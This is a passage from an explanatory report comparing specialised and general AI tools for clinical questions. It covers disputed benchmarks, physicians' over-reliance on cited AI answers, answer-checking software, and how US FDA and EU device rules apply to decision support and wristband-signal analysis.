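A panel of three AI models graded the first round of tests. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the researchers added the 100 physicians' questions after peer reviewers objected that the benchmark questions might have been in the general models' training data. Twelve physicians, three per answer, graded the answers to the added questions for correctness, completeness, clarity and safety without knowing which system had written them.

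OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper. It repeated the objection about training data and alleged a conflict of interest, because the researchers had earlier asked for access to its software to power their own medical AI. Oermann replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests and stood by the results. UpToDate's owner, Wolters Kluwer, objected that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce it. Its chief medical officer added that the researchers had "confused clinical quality and complete-sounding answers", according to The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots*.

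The objection about training data is a good one for the two public benchmarks but does not apply to the 100 physicians' questions, which were never public. Those questions have a different weakness, which is that doctors had chosen to put them to a general model and may ask a specialised tool other kinds of question. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, also told Spichak that general models had an advantage with human graders because they write more fluently.

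Another team reported the opposite result less than two weeks after OpenEvidence first contacted them. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 US physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. For accuracy, the win difference (the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost) was +24.7 points for OpenEvidence, −1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5.

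OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, but the researchers have no affiliation with the company, and a statistician analyzed the results without knowing which system was which. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians the company emailed completed the survey. The advantage was smaller, but still present, among physicians without an OpenEvidence account and on HealthBench questions.

The physicians' ratings are better evidence of preference than of accuracy. They took a median of 127 seconds to compare two answers on five criteria, which leaves little time to check a source. In the main analysis they saw no citations, yet OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8 points, was for source quality. Length also affected the ratings, since every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was longer. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its pairs.

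Palmer also reports a safety test by the research network ARISE, which used cases from real consultations with specialists. Four specialised tools, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general models. Most errors omitted critical recommendations. This is the strongest result for specialised tools, because the researchers scored harm directly instead of asking doctors which answer they liked.

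### What the comparisons show about retrieval

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of retrieval, because the products also differ in their language models, instructions, sources and answer length. Feng and colleagues turned on web search for all three general models, so all four of their systems could search. The NYU result could be due to OpenEvidence retrieving poor passages, having a weaker language model, or giving answers that were too brief for the graders. Such results are useful for choosing a product, but not for deciding whether to add a literature search to one.

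That decision needs a test of the same model with and without search. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) ran one in dermatology, reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and searches again if it judges the evidence insufficient. On established exam-style questions, it raised GPT-5's accuracy only from 92.7% to 93.0%. On questions about cases published after the models' training, it raised GPT-5's accuracy from 77.1% to 80.5% and that of a weaker model, Gemma 3, from 37.5% to 60.2%. These figures cover only the questions for which CORA judged its evidence sufficient, fewer than half of the total, so the average gain over all questions could be smaller.

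### Citations and over-reliance

Over-reliance, or automation bias, is the tendency to accept a program's advice even when it is wrong. Citations could reduce it by letting clinicians check an answer, or increase it by making a wrong answer look authoritative. There seems to be no good published figure for how often clinicians open the cited papers in ordinary use.

Chanda and colleagues studied what happens when doctors do check the sources. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

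Their reaction to CORA depended strongly on whether they thought a source supported it.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

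The second row is worrying because physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when CORA was wrong but seemed to have a supporting source.

This does not prove that the citations caused the change of mind. The researchers did not randomly vary the citations, and a physician already persuaded by an answer may judge its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. There were also only 23 cases. A better test would show some physicians a wrong answer with references and others the same answer without them.

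CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have scored higher by always accepting its answer. But they would then have been wrong in all 48 decisions in which they were right and CORA was wrong. The aim is to keep those 48 while accepting more of the good advice, and the physicians' judgment of the sources was only a partial guide to which advice to accept.

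Other experiments show that doctors often miss errors. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a randomised trial in *NEJM AI* in which physicians who saw faulty recommendations from a language model scored 76%, compared with 90% in the control group. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The training evidently did not prevent the bias, but without an untrained group the trial could not show whether it helped. Ashoo also describes a simulation in which junior clinicians spotted only 15.8% of the false statements in text by GPT-4o and did no better when the stakes were higher.

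Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A real product might be wrong less often, which could make its errors harder to notice.

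Doctors can also rely on AI too little. In a trial in the ARISE study, physicians who used AI did better on the safety test than those without it, but they frequently ignored good advice, according to Palmer. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early studies, concludes that OpenEvidence often reinforced decisions instead of changing them. In those studies, OpenEvidence did not invent citations, but it sometimes misinterpreted the papers it cited. Pharmacy researchers in Wisconsin found a dangerously high drug dose among its errors, according to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026).

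### Summaries of patients' own device data

Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, studied a task closer to the invented patient's case. They asked 16 health professionals to review a year of synthetic data on physical activity, sitting time, blood pressure and sleep for people at risk of heart disease. Everyone saw the charts both with and without summaries by a language model, then explored the data by asking questions in a chat window.

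The professionals valued the summaries for giving a quick overview of data that would take a long time to read. They worried about over-reliance, privacy and losing their own skills. They also wanted summaries better tailored to each person, which is unsurprising because the summaries compared everyone with the same fixed World Health Organization recommendations.

Pakianathan and colleagues observe that the professionals started their exploration from what the summary mentioned. This saves time if the summary mentions the right things. But if the invented patient's summary reported his sleep and left out his heart rate, his doctor might never open the heart rate chart. The study did not test whether this happens, because it measured the professionals' opinions and experience, not how many errors they caught. The system did not search the literature or give medical advice.

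### Checking answers before the doctor acts

One response to over-reliance is to have separate software check the AI's answer. MDCalc, a company known for its online medical calculators, launched such a tool, CrossCover, in 2026. According to *MDCalc CrossCover Verifies Clinical Generative AI* (Yesil, 2026), the tool removes details that identify the patient from the clinician's question before it reaches the AI system, then compares the system's answer with established medical evidence.

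Such a check could catch a wrong dose or an outdated recommendation. It is less likely to help when every statement in the answer is true but something important is missing. For example, a report on the invented patient that left out the question of beta-blockers could pass. Yesil also notes that the tool adds a step to the clinician's work, that it is limited by the databases it searches, and that accuracy checks do not guarantee better patient outcomes.

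### The US rule on decision support software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products intended to diagnose or treat disease as medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a device if it meets all four conditions in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The table applies these conditions to a tool that answers doctors' typed questions and to a system that interprets the invented patient's wristband recordings.

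| Condition | Literature tool | Wristband system |
|---|---|---|
| It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system | Meets it | Fails, because it analyzes his pulse |
| It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as patient details, studies or guidelines | Meets it | Meets it for the studies, but not for the raw recording |
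| It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional | Meets it if only professionals use it | Fails if the report goes to the patient |
| The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations, and the maker does not intend them to be the main basis for a decision | Depends on how clearly it presents the evidence | Harder to meet, because a doctor cannot easily review how software turned a pulse into a finding |

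This explains why doctors can use tools such as OpenEvidence without FDA review. Wolters Kluwer describes UpToDate Expert AI as a clinical decision support tool in the United States. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) notes that the FDA has recently signalled looser oversight of some decision support software. In January 2026, the agency revised its guidance to say it would generally not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software is otherwise exempt. The agency can't waive the first condition in this way for all signal analysis, because Congress wrote that condition into the statute.

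The fourth condition is based on the assumption that doctors who can see the evidence can judge it. The results of Chanda and colleagues cast doubt on this. The physicians in their study gave up correct answers most often when they had looked at the sources and found them convincing, so a tool can meet the legal condition and still mislead its users.

### Where a system that does both falls

A system that analyzes a signal very likely includes a medical device, even if it also searches the literature and adds references. The system that reads brain scans and the one that detects heart rhythm disorders would both fail the first condition if a company sold them to US clinics for diagnosis.

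The law treats each function of a product separately, however. The FDA regulates the signal analysis and may examine how the literature search affects it, but it cannot regulate an exempt search as a device just because both are in one product. A developer could therefore split the system into software that produces the signal finding, with FDA clearance if needed, and a search tool that explains the finding.

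Whether the search tool is exempt depends on what it receives. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted a "pattern" as repeated or sequential measurements, so a single laboratory glucose result is ordinary medical information but readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. By this reading:

- If the invented patient's doctor types "resting heart rate 74, usually 62", the tool receives ordinary medical information and is probably exempt, provided it meets the other conditions.
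- If the tool receives 60 days of readings and calculates that the latest is 4 standard deviations above the mean, it is analyzing a pattern and is probably a device.
- If it receives the finished finding from other software, its status is less clear. The 2022 guidance expected patient information to have a well-understood relevance to the decision. A resting heart rate probably qualifies, but an overnight RMSSD from a wristband may not.

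A wristband maker could use another exclusion in the same law, which covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The message "Your heart rate was above your usual range last night" might qualify, but "This pattern suggests an infection" would not. Adding a literature search makes statements about disease more likely, since most medical papers are about diseases.

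An exemption does not remove the doctor's responsibility. A 2024 policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, makes the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI (quoted by Ashoo).

### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745), software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or monitoring disease in individual patients. A plain search engine for medical papers is not a device, but a system that uses one patient's measurements to suggest a diagnosis is, whether or not it shows its sources. The regulation has no equivalent of the US exclusion for software that lets doctors review the basis for its recommendations.

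Under Rule 11 of the regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. Class IIa is the second-lowest of four main risk classes. The software is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body has to assess products in class IIa or higher before they are sold.

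A device that contains AI and needs such an assessment also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act (2024/1689). In late 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and loosening the classification of medical software, so developers need to check which version is in force. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically. Awareness may not be enough, since the physicians in the *NEJM AI* trial had 20 hours of training and still followed faulty advice.
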